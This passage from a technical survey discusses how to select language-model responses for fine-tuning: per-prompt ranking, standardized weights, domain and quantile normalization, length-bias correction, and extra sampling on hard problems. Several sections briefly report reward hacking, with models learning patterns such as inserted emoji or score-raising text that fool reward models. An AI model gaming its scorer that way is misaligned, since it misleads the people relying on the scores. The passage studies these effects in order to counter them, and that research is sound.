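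BOND's training objective has two parts. One is ordinary fine-tuning on winners, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to responses that best-of-n would choose. The other penalizes it for writing responses that best-of-n would rarely choose, and uses log p as the reward. Going from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises log p by 0.69, but going from the 80th to the 90th raises it by only 0.12, so this part mainly steers the model away from its worst responses. On XSum, a news summarization task, an equal mixture of the two parts with n = 8 brought the model close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures, while fine-tuning on winners alone produced summaries that ranked lower on average. Rejection sampling may therefore not be the most effective way to use a ranking, even when the ranking is sound.

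*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives the same weight for a different purpose. Its method trains a model that will still write n responses to each request after training, and tries to improve the best of them. The weight n p^(n−1) measures how much making a response slightly more likely would raise its chance of being the best of the n. The method estimates p from the response's rank among those sampled for the same prompt during reinforcement learning. Jacobson and colleagues also replace raw rewards with p, which they interpret as a win rate against the model's other responses, so that one setting for the trade-off between quality and waiting time can be used for every prompt.

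### One winner, several winners, or weights

Keeping only the best of n responses to each prompt discards the other n − 1, some of which may be almost as good. A developer can instead keep the top k, whose average quantile is (2n − k + 1) / (2n + 2) when scores are continuous. For eight responses, that is 0.89 for the best one, 0.83 for the best two and 0.72 for the best four. Keeping two instead of one therefore doubles the data and lowers the average quantile only slightly, which may be worthwhile when good prompts are scarce.

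A developer can also keep more responses and weight them by how they compare with others to the same prompt. The usual way is to standardize each score:

z = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score for that prompt and σ is the standard deviation. Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, introduces AdvDistill, which trains a small model on all eight of a teacher's responses to each prompt. Each response gets a weight proportional to e^(z/τ), where a lower τ favors the best responses more strongly, and the eight weights add up to 1. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, use z to decide at random which responses to keep. Their method keeps every response that scores above the prompt's average, and keeps one below it with probability e^(z/β), which falls as the response gets worse.

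The following table applies both formulas to prompts 3 and 5 from Lambert's matrix, with τ and β set to 1.

| Rank within prompt | Prompt 3: score | Training weight | Chance of keeping | Prompt 5: score | Training weight | Chance of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 61% | 100% | 0.6 | 61% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 26% | 100% | 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 8% | 48% | 0.4 | 10% | 64% |
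| 4 | 0.3 | 5% | 32% | 0.3 | 4% | 26% |

The scores for prompt 3 are spread twice as widely as those for prompt 5, but the training weights are almost the same because dividing by σ removes the difference in spread. This is useful if the reward model uses a wider scale on some prompts, but harmful if the responses to prompt 5 really are more alike.

In AdvDistill, for instance, the reward is one point for correct formatting plus twice a correctness score that also favors brevity. Suppose four of the eight responses to a problem are right and four are wrong, but they are otherwise equal. The two groups' rewards differ by 2, and their standardized scores are +1 and −1. If instead all eight are right, but four are 200 tokens long and four are 220, the rewards differ by only about 0.005, yet the standardized scores are still +1 and −1. With τ = 1, each shorter answer then gets more than seven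 times the weight of each longer one, the same ratio as between right and wrong answers in the first case. Padarha adds 10⁻⁸ to σ, but that only prevents division by zero.

Standardizing magnifies trivial differences when the spread of scores for a prompt is no larger than the scorer's error, because it divides by the standard deviation σ. This is most likely on very easy prompts and when a low sampling temperature makes the responses nearly identical. A developer can add a larger constant to σ, skip prompts with very little spread, or subtract the average without dividing. Top-one selection can also depend on a trivial gap, but it doesn't make the gap look larger.

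The experiments do not show which version works best. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, Padarha's AdvDistill scored 91.5% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, compared with 72.9% for fine-tuning on the best response alone. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, it scored 23.6%, compared with 30.1%. AdvDistill also used eight responses per prompt instead of one and penalized wrong answers, so the differences cannot be attributed to the weighting alone. Ge and colleagues used their filter for preference training and reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. They cut output length by up to about 80% while keeping a shopping assistant's tool calls about as accurate, but much of the reduction came from a length penalty in the reward.

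Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found a drawback to standardized scores in reinforcement learning for image generators. On a benchmark of complicated scenes, training this way raised one model's average score for a single image from 0.18 to 0.24. But when each model drew 128 images and kept the best, the original model scored 0.685 and the trained model scored 0.666. Training had improved typical images but made excellent ones rarer. A version that put more weight on the top ranks scored 0.23 for a single image and 0.70 for the best of 128. It is unclear whether the same thing happens when people fine-tune language models on weighted responses, but this result is a reason to check more than the average score.

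### Whether the mix of prompts survives

Ranking within each prompt preserves the mix of prompts if each prompt contributes the same number of responses, as the earlier two-domain example showed. It does not improve a badly chosen set of prompts, but the developer chose the proportions and can change them directly.

Some methods that compare responses only within a prompt do not meet the condition about equal numbers. Under the Ada-RS rule, ignoring its length penalty, if seven of eight responses to an easy prompt succeed, the filter keeps all seven because they score above the prompt's average. If only one of eight succeeds on a hard prompt, that one is the only response certain to be kept. With β = 0.1 the filter would keep about 1.2 responses on average, so the easy prompt would supply roughly six times as many examples. AdvDistill's weights avoid this because they add up to 1 for each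 prompt, but Padarha drops any prompt for which all eight answers are wrong, which removes the hardest ones. Even with equal numbers of examples, domains can supply unequal numbers of tokens if the winning responses are much longer in some than in others.

Keeping the prompts does not guarantee that the model keeps its skills. In *Llama 2*, the third version of the chat model was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, even though the team had selected the best response to each prompt. Until then, they had chosen only from responses written by the previous version. The problem largely went away when they also included top responses from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the remedy suggests that the responses had become less varied, which no rule about the mix of prompts would prevent.

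### Weak winners, ties and length

A high quantile means only that a response is good compared with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. All four attempts will be wrong on about 66% of such problems (0.9⁴), and best-of-4 will then put a wrong answer into the training set. Unclear prompts cause the same trouble, as explained in the case for a pooled threshold.

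Defenders of per-prompt ranking reply that one can add a minimum score or filter the prompts first. Padarha removed prompts with no correct answer, and RubricHub applied a common threshold and then chose the best remaining response. A minimum based on an automatic correctness check is consistent with the original argument, since a pass means the same thing on every prompt. Jacobson and colleagues themselves make an exception for such checks.

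A minimum reward-model score brings back the comparison across prompts that ranking within each prompt is meant to avoid, but it relies on that comparison much less than a strict pooled threshold does. Suppose the winning responses in two equally common domains have the bell-curve scores of the earlier example, with averages of 1 and 0. A minimum that removes the lowest 10% of all winners raises the first domain's share from 50% to about 54%, while keeping only the top 30% would raise it to 77%. A low minimum can therefore remove many of the worst examples without changing the mix of domains much, as long as very low scores indicate bad responses.

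Ties are a more basic limit. If six of eight answers pass a correctness check, the check cannot rank those six, even if one is a clear explanation and another reached the right number by luck. Selecting by such a check also does almost nothing on prompts the model usually gets right. At a pass rate of 90%, best-of-4 makes passing answers only 1.11 times as common, whereas with continuous scores it can make the best responses up to four times as common. Language models that grade on a scale of 1 to 10 also produce many ties. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but different scores do not always reflect a real difference in quality. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the standard model of comparisons has no outcome for "equally good".

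Sessa and colleagues allow any fixed order for breaking ties, and Yang and colleagues count a tie as half a win when calculating win rates. Both conventions keep the mathematics consistent, but neither identifies the better answer. For selecting data, breaking ties at random is safer than using an order that happens to favor some feature of the text, and using a second scorer is better still. The brevity term in AdvDistill's reward breaks ties among correct answers in favor of the shortest, which may not be the most useful for training.

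Finally, ranking within a prompt removes only errors that all its responses share. Suppose a score consists of true quality, a prompt offset and a bonus for length:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x) + b · length(y).

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels c(x) but leaves b times their difference in length. If b is positive, the longer response has an unearned advantage, and drawing more responses makes it more likely that a long one will be among them. In RAFT's main run, average response length rose 7%, from 145.4 to 156.2, while PPO reduced it to 127.8. People may have wanted some of RAFT's increase, since the preferred replies in the dataset were also longer than the rejected ones, at 154.2 against 144.3.

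Dong and colleagues saw a clearer case in an earlier experiment, where the reward model mistakenly favored emoji and the # symbol. The language model soon began inserting them at random places in its responses. They noticed the problem because the selected data had become less diverse, and fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected examples. Length is harder to handle this way because long answers are often long for good reason. Padarha builds a length penalty into the reward before comparing responses, as do Ge and colleagues. In Ada-RS, the penalty grows with the share of attempts that solve the prompt, so long reasoning is penalized lightly on hard problems and more heavily on easy ones.

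## The case for adjusting scores by domain or length before pooling

A developer may trust a reward model to compare answers to two different mathematics problems but doubt that it can compare a proof with a sonnet. A pooled threshold relies on both kinds of comparison, and per-prompt ranking uses neither. Adjusting scores by domain is a middle option that compares responses across prompts within a domain but removes the differences between domains before pooling. Per-prompt ranking and a pooled threshold are the extreme cases of this method, where each prompt is its own domain or the whole pool is one domain, respectively.

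Researchers adjusted other selection scores by domain before they did the same with rewards. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) rescaled a measure of each training example's influence on a model so that the scores within each domain, such as music or home automation, had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Putting domains on one scale

Let r be a response's score, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its domain. Let n be the number of responses in that domain and k the number that score no higher than r. In the first three rows of the table, the developer applies a single cut-off t to the adjusted scores from all domains.

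| Method | Rule | Raw score a response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain centering | keep if r − m ≥ t | m + t |
| Domain z-scores | keep if (r − m)/s ≥ t | m + t·s |
| Quantile normalization | keep if k/n > t | above the lowest-scoring fraction t of its domain |
| Separate thresholds | keep if r ≥ τ, with a different τ for each domain | τ |
| Fixed quotas | keep the K highest, with K set for each domain | the Kth-highest score in its domain |

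None of these rules changes the order of scores within a domain, so each keeps the highest-scoring responses there. They differ only in how many responses they select from each domain. Centering does not correct for differences in spread, as the earlier bell-curve example showed. Z-scores do, but they leave differences in shape, so extra responses can still be selected from a domain where a few score far above the rest. Quantile normalization also removes differences in shape.

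Selecting from the whole pool by within-domain quantiles is the same as keeping an equal top percentage of each domain. If no scores tie, the quantiles in a domain of n responses are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, whatever the scores. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore keeps the top 30% of every domain. For example, it keeps 2,400 of 8,000 mathematics responses and 600 of 2,000 writing responses. The two procedures can differ only when scores tie or when 30% of a domain's responses is not a whole number.

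Quantile normalization preserves the pool's existing mix of domains. A developer who wants a different mix can set quotas, such as 1,500 responses from each domain. Djuhera and colleagues used task categories as well as quality scores to build their TuluTalk dataset. Separate thresholds are useful when a score means different things in different domains or when one domain needs a stricter filter. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) filtered out padding, which is reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer. During reinforcement learning, Parekh and Goyal discarded attempts with an average padding score of 0.2 or more in competitive programming, but used a limit of 0.5 in three other domains.

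The next table applies the adjustments to ten responses, of which the developer can keep four.

| Domain | Raw score | Centered | Z-score | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.6 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 2.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.8 | −0.40 | −0.71 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.4 | −0.80 | −1.41 | 0.2 |
| Writing | 1.6 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.0 |
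| Writing | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Writing | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Writing | −0.2 | −0.56 | −0.63 | 0.4 |
| Writing | −1.0 | −1.36 | −1.52 | 0.2 |

A pooled cut on raw scores keeps four mathematics responses and no writing, because the best piece of writing scores 1.6 and the fourth mathematics response scores 1.8. Within-domain quantiles keep two of each, as do centering and z-scores. These methods give different results if the developer can keep only three responses. Centering keeps two pieces of writing and one mathematics response, because the writing scores are more spread out. Z-scores keep two mathematics responses and one piece of writing. Under quantile normalization, the second-best responses in the two domains tie for third place.

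These adjustments can go badly wrong with pass-or-fail scores. Suppose 90% of attempts pass in one domain and 10% pass in another. Both domains have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a pass has a z-score of 0.33 in the easy domain and 3 in the hard one. Selecting by z-score from the pooled data would take every pass in the hard domain before any in the easy one, even though a pass means the same thing in both. If the developer wants a certain number of correct answers from each domain, a quota is a more direct way to get it.

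### The assumption behind quantile normalization

Quantile normalization became popular in genetics. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, and small differences in how laboratories prepare or scan the arrays can raise all the readings on one array relative to another. In *A comparison of normalization methods for high density oligonucleotide array data*, Bolstad, Irizarry and colleagues (2003) wanted to remove the "obscuring" variation that the experiment introduces while keeping "interesting" variation, such as a difference between diseased and normal tissue.

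Their method sorts the readings on each array, averages the highest readings across arrays, then the second-highest, and so on. It replaces each reading with the average for its rank and puts the readings back in their original order. For the ten responses above, the method gives the best response in each domain a score of 2.3, the average of 3.0 and 1.6. The second-best responses both get 1.75, and the remaining pairs get 1.35, 0.8 and 0.2. These averages select the same responses as the quantiles in the table, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

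Bolstad and colleagues tested quantile normalization partly on groups of five arrays that measured the same biological material at the same concentration. Any differences within a group had to come from the experiment, so removing them could only help. Quantile normalization reduced the variation between arrays slightly more than the alternatives did, and was the fastest of the methods that used all the arrays together.

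Quantile normalization assumes that all groups have the same true distribution and removes real differences when they don't, as Hicks and Irizarry (2015) explain in *quantro*. Tissues may differ in this way, and so may domains. Their test compares how much distributions vary between groups with how much they vary within groups. It found no overall difference between lung cells from smokers, nonsmokers and people with asthma, but a clear one between brain and liver tissue, for which they considered quantile normalization inappropriate.

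They also compared always normalizing with running the test first, in a simulation using measurements at about 450,000 sites in the genome. When 1% of sites truly differed between two groups, both approaches produced 873 false discoveries. When 10% differed, always normalizing produced 6,583, while running the test first produced 4,887.

A developer could run a similar test on reward scores by treating each prompt's scores as one sample and each domain as a group. If domains differ no more than prompts within a domain do, there is little to adjust. If they differ more, the test cannot show whether the reward model is biased toward one domain or the responses there are better. Hicks and Irizarry note the same limit in genetics, where the data alone cannot separate technical causes from biological ones. One remedy in genetics is to add a known quantity of genetic material to every sample as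 a control. For reward scores, the equivalent would be a set of responses in each domain that people have already rated for quality.

### Removing part of the gap

With such ratings, a developer does not have to choose between keeping the whole gap and removing all of it. Suppose the expected quality of a response depends on its score in this way:

expected quality = a + bW(r − m) + bB·m.

Here bW is how much expected quality rises with each extra point within a domain, and bB is how much it rises with each extra point in the domain's average. If the developer can keep K responses and wants the highest total quality, the best choice is the K with the highest expected quality. The constant a does not affect the order, and neither does dividing by bW, provided bW is positive. The developer can therefore rank responses by

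(r − m) + (bB/bW)m = r − (1 − bB/bW)m.

The best ranking comes from subtracting a fraction of the domain's average score, 1 − bB/bW, from each response's score. If an extra point predicts the same gain in quality between domains as within them, the fraction is zero and raw scores are best. If differences between domain averages don't predict quality, the fraction is one, which means full centering. It exceeds one when domains with higher scores have worse responses, and falls below zero when scores understate the real differences in quality between domains.

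For example, suppose human ratings are higher by 0.5 for each extra point of reward score within a domain, but by only 0.2 for each extra point in the domain's average. The developer should then subtract 60% of each domain's average from its scores. In the ten-response example, this keeps three mathematics responses and one piece of writing. Subtracting anywhere from about 11% to 70% of the average gives the same result, while subtracting all of it keeps two of each. In the earlier bell-curve example, where domain A averaged one point more than domain B and the developer kept the top 30%, removing half the gap would reduce A's share of the training data from 77% to 64%.

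The formula also shows that adjustment helps only when a one-point difference in score predicts a smaller difference in quality between domains than within them. Suppose half the variation in domain averages comes from real quality and half from arbitrary offsets, so that bB is 0.5. If scores are accurate within domains, bW is 1 and the developer should remove half the gap between domains. But if scores within domains are equally unreliable, bW is also 0.5 and raw scores give the best ranking, even though the gap between domains is unreliable.

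Estimating bB is harder than estimating bW because a developer with 50,000 rated responses in six domains has plenty of data for bW but only six domain averages for bB. The ratings must also be comparable across domains, and a rater who gives both a proof and a poem 4 out of 5 may not mean the same thing by it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried partial adjustment with prompt averages instead of domain averages, and the best fraction on their development prompts was zero for nearly every reward model.

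The formula also assumes that bW is the same in every domain, which is doubtful because reward models are more reliable in some domains than in others. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, compared four small reward models on pairs of responses that at least one of the four had ranked correctly. The models chose the better response 59% to 71% of the time on precise instruction following and 85% to 98% on safety.

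Taking the same top fraction from each domain therefore doesn't guarantee equal quality. As a rough example, suppose quality and scores follow bell curves, and a reward model orders random pairs correctly 65% of the time in one domain and 93% in another. The average quality of the top 30% by score would then be about 0.5 standard deviations above the domain's mean in the first and 1.1 in the second. Where the reward model is weak, improving it or having people check a sample helps a developer more than refining the adjustment.

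### Pre-PPO

ByteDance used domain normalization to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts, mostly in mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, to an initial one million, but the larger set did not improve the trained model. Their scorer compared each response with a reference, which was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier responses for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the response was as good as the reference, and about 90% of the new prompts scored higher.

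When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references. The model had learned to include patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, which is known as reward hacking. This problem was more common and severe at higher scores. They therefore developed Pre-PPO, which normalizes scores within each domain, keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and adds them to the original million. They reasoned that low-scoring prompts are harder to learn from and less open to hacking. They normalized first because score distributions differed between domains, but they do not say which formula they used.

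On the harder of two test sets, Pre-PPO raised the overall score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Also training on coding and mathematics first raised it to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the full method scored 67.6, compared with 64.4 for training on the original prompts. In a model with about 25 billion parameters, keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping the lowest-scoring 10%.

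These results support choosing low-scoring prompts for reinforcement learning, but they don't show whether normalization helped, because Shen and colleagues did not compare Pre-PPO with a version that took the lowest 10% by raw score. One of their follow-up tests suggests that treating domains alike hurt performance. When they put back some of the mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded, overall performance improved marginally. In those domains, the scorer had correct answers to compare with, so a high score was less likely to reflect hacking and gave less reason to drop the prompt.

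The same finding points to a risk in fine-tuning on high-scoring responses. If the highest-scoring stories are the ones that exploit the reward model, keeping the top 30% of stories will select them, as a pooled threshold would. Adjusting by domain corrects the number of stories in the training set, but it doesn't change which stories rank highest.

### Length as a continuous group

Many reward models favor long responses. A developer could sort responses into bands of similar length and center the scores in each band, but length varies continuously, so researchers usually fit a curve instead. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the average score at each length and subtract it:

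adjusted score = r − r̂(length),

where r̂(length) is the average score that the curve predicts for a response of that length.

LOWESS, a standard smoothing method, fits the curve of reward score against length. For each response, it fits a straight line to the responses closest in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the curve, so a few outliers don't distort it. The method needs no new training or human labels, and it adjusted 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

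Huang and colleagues tested the length correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they subtracted a small fixed penalty for each character before fitting the curve, accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points, though the worst-affected models lost about one point. Using the same approach to correct for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised accuracy by an average of 1.86 points.

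A fixed length penalty is simpler than a fitted curve, but its effect depends on the reward model's scale. Subtracting 0.001 per character takes a full point off a 1,000-character response, which may be trivial for one reward model and large for another. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7b, the researchers measured how much a language model's win rate changed when they told it to be brief or detailed. Their measure of this change was 37.8% with the fixed penalty and 11.8% with the fitted curve.

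They also used the corrected scores to train language models with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. In four combinations of language model and reward model, the correction raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7 to 10 points over raw scores. The length adjustment in that win rate favors a method that shortens responses. Because they selected responses within each prompt, the gain came from choosing different responses and not from changing the mix of domains.

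The correction assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average. This is false on RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues multiplied the fitted curve by a constant to control the strength of the correction, and accuracy was highest at 1.4, above the full correction of 1. This fits the partial-adjustment formula, where the best fraction exceeds one if groups with higher scores are in fact worse. On prompts that ask for a detailed report, a longer response may well be better, and the best constant could be below one.

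#### When a pooled correction overshoots

When a curve is fitted to a whole pool, differences between kinds of prompt can also show up as an effect of response length. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has responses of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.47 for every 100 words. Subtracting that line gives the shorter response to each prompt a lead of about 0.47 and removes nearly all of the two-point gap between the prompts, even though that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

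Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found signs of this problem when they retested the method on five reward models. For responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation between score and length across the whole pool fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, all five ended up favoring longer responses. Choosing the best of n responses with corrected scores improved some results and worsened others, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points in one GSM8K test.

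A developer can separate the effect of length on reward score from the effect of the prompt by comparing responses to the same prompt. The estimate then doesn't depend on which prompts get long answers, though it still assumes that longer responses to a prompt are no better on average. When there are too few responses per prompt, fitting a separate curve of score against length for each domain is a compromise.

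A length correction may not work on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction learned on other data to scores on RewardBench 2. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model and did not change significantly for another.

Even a correction that works can increase a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with three strengths of length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average response was 170 tokens, down from 204 with no penalty, but the model was also more confident and its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. They suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, which adds words and which reward models already tend to score lower. Selecting fine-tuning data is a milder form of optimization, but a developer who favors shorter responses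 should still check whether the selected ones express less uncertainty.

### Choosing the groups

Whoever defines the domains also decides which score gaps to remove. Suppose the mathematics prompts in a pool are half grade-school exercises and half competition problems, and responses to the exercises score one standard deviation higher. Keeping the top 30% of mathematics responses preserves the subject's share of the training set, but exercises then make up 77% of the mathematics data, like domain A in the bell-curve example. The developer can treat the two kinds of problem as separate domains, though each may contain further groups with their own gaps.

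Domain labels matter more when scores are adjusted by domain. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem proving a theorem, and the response scores 1.5. If it were added to the five writing responses in the example, it would rank second of six and probably be kept, but if it were added to the mathematics responses, it would rank fifth of six and probably be dropped. Under a pooled threshold, the label would make no difference. Using the source dataset as the domain avoids ambiguous cases, but selection would then keep the same percentage of responses from a carefully edited collection as from a careless one.

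Splitting the pool more finely also leaves fewer responses for estimating each average. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 independent responses will typically be off by 0.2, compared with 0.05 for 400. Several responses to one prompt add less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. If half the variation in scores lies between prompts, 1,000 responses, ten to each of 100 prompts, estimate the domain average about as precisely as 180 independent responses.

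Quantiles have their own difficulty with small groups. The top response in any group has a quantile of 1, whether it beat four others or 4,000. If a developer divides 1,000 responses into 200 groups of five and wants the top 100, 200 responses tie for first place. The developer can merge similar groups, or pull the average of a small group toward the average M of the whole pool:

adjusted average = (n·m + 100·M)/(n + 100).

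The constant 100 is only an example. It places the average for a group of 25 responses one fifth of the way from M to the group's own m, so subtracting that average removes about 20% of the gap between m and M. For a group of 10,000, it removes nearly all of the gap.

The main objection to the middle position is that it can erase real differences in quality. If a strong model wrote the mathematics responses in a pool and a weak one wrote the stories, the best stories may be worse than the average mathematics solution. Quantile normalization would still keep the same share of each. In the ten-response example, selecting two responses from each domain instead of four mathematics responses lowers the average raw score from 2.4 to about 2.0. If the scores are accurate, keeping writing in the training set this way lowers the quality of the selected data.

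A developer can preserve some of the quality differences between domains by subtracting a fixed reference model's average score in each domain, instead of the pool's average. Good mathematics responses then keep their advantage if they improve on the reference by more than the stories do. But this depends on the reference model being about equally good in every domain. If it writes poor fiction, mediocre stories will look like large improvements and be selected over better responses from other domains.

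## The case for drawing more samples on hard prompts

The selection rules discussed so far all choose among responses the model has already written. If none of those responses solves a hard problem, lowering the threshold, ranking within the prompt or rescaling the scores will not provide a correct one to train on. Some developers therefore sample more responses for hard prompts than for easy ones.

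Difficulty skews the data even when the scorer is a correctness check with no bias between domains. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the developer draws ten responses to each. On average, nine responses to the easy problem and one to the hard problem will be correct, so keeping every correct response gives the easy problem nine times as many training examples. Keeping only one correct response per problem evens this out when both problems have one, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the hard problem will have none.

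A model that attempts a problem n times with success rate p produces np correct responses on average, and its chance of producing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.9 for an easy problem and 0.1 for a hard one, doubling the attempts on each from 10 to 20 cuts the chance of getting no correct responses to the hard problem from 35% to 12%. The easy problem still produces nine times as many correct responses on average, and changing that ratio requires choosing the number of attempts according to p. Collecting k correct responses takes k/p attempts on average, so collecting ten takes about 11 attempts on the easy problem and 100 on the hard one.

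### DART-Math

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this skew in MetaMathQA, a widely used synthetic training set. Part of the set consists of new solutions to the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted by people into five levels of difficulty. MetaMathQA's creators drew the same number of responses to each problem and kept the correct ones. At Level 5, the hardest, 51.1% of the problems had no response in the dataset, compared with about 2% at Level 1. Level 5 was the largest group of problems in MATH but supplied only 10.5% of the new solutions.

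Tong and colleagues proposed setting a target for the number of correct responses instead of the number of attempts. Their Uniform rule keeps sampling until every problem has the same number of correct responses, which was 40 in the main experiments. Their Prop2Diff rule sets each problem's target in proportion to its fail rate, the fraction of sampled responses that are wrong. The target is 192 correct responses for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem. Because some problems may never reach their target, both rules cap the number of attempts and keep any correct responses the model has produced by then.

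For the two problems with success rates of 90% and 10%, the rules work out as follows.

| Rule | Attempts (easy : hard) | Correct responses (easy : hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attempts | 1 : 1 | 9 : 1 |
| Uniform | 1 : 9 | 1 : 1 |
| Prop2Diff | 1 : 81 | 1 : 9 |

Prop2Diff reverses the original skew but requires many attempts. Its finished dataset contains an average of 107 responses to each Level 5 problem and 8.5 to each grade-school problem from GSM8K.

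To test the rules, Tong and colleagues used one model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, to generate all the responses to the training problems in MATH and GSM8K. They built a dataset of about 590,000 examples under each rule, and a baseline of the same size using the same number of attempts at every problem. They then fine-tuned four models on each dataset. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

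| Model trained | Average: equal attempts | Average: Uniform | Average: Prop2Diff | GSM8K: equal attempts | GSM8K: Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |

On Llama3-8B, Uniform raised the average by 3.5 points and Prop2Diff by 4.5. The gains on the two stronger models were about one point or less. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems, so new problems would help them more than new solutions to old ones. Prop2Diff also lowered GSM8K accuracy on every model, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, while Uniform never did. Such a drop is to be expected when easy problems get less of the training data.

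The matched baseline rules out the number of examples as an explanation, but not the amount of text, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions. The fail rate also depends on the model that produced it, a limitation *ScaleDiff* (2025) raises about this kind of measure. Tong and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL's fail rates to choose data for all four models, although a problem hard for a 7-billion-parameter model may be easy for one with 70 billion.

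The sampling took about 150 million responses and 160 days on an A100 graphics processor, mostly for the last few problems. Getting 90% of problems to their Prop2Diff target would take somewhat more than 15 million responses, and Tong and colleagues think this might have worked nearly as well. The data can also serve many training runs, so the computing time matters less to a developer who publishes or reuses the data than to one who has to sample again from each new version of a model.

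#### Why one response per hard problem was not enough

A remedy that needs less compute would be to sample all problems equally and then make sure that each has at least one correct response. Tong and colleagues found that this did little for accuracy on MATH. They conclude that complex problems need more training examples than simple ones.

With equal attempts, about 15% of MATH's 7,500 training problems had no correct response. Adding one for each would put every problem in the training set, but it would add only about 1,100 examples to a dataset of 590,000 and hardly change the proportions. But when the dataset was small, Prop2Diff could leave some easy problems with no response, and guaranteeing one for each raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points.

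### Limiting the easy problems instead

A developer can also reduce the skew without drawing extra samples, by discarding surplus solutions to easy problems. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, did this in ReST-EM, a simplified version of the ReST method. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each problem in APPS, a coding dataset. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, to preserve diversity and avoid overfitting on the easier problems.

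The table compares this limit with the alternatives, using 32 attempts per problem.

| Success rate | Correct responses from 32 attempts | Kept with a limit of ten | Attempts needed for ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 10 | 11 |
| 50% | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

The limit cuts the ratio between the 90% and 10% problems from 9:1 to about 3:1. It makes easy and medium problems equally common, but it can't add correct solutions for the hardest ones. A problem with a 1% success rate still has no correct solution 72% of the time. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems.

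Accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, and most on problems that the original model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It rose less on problems solved less than 25% of the time, possibly because the method supplies few solutions to the hardest problems, though these may also be harder to learn. The gains reflect the whole training method, not only the limit.

### Dividing a fixed sampling budget

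Tong and colleagues let the total number of samples grow until most problems had enough correct responses. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts. They worked with RAFT, which normally draws the same number for each prompt.

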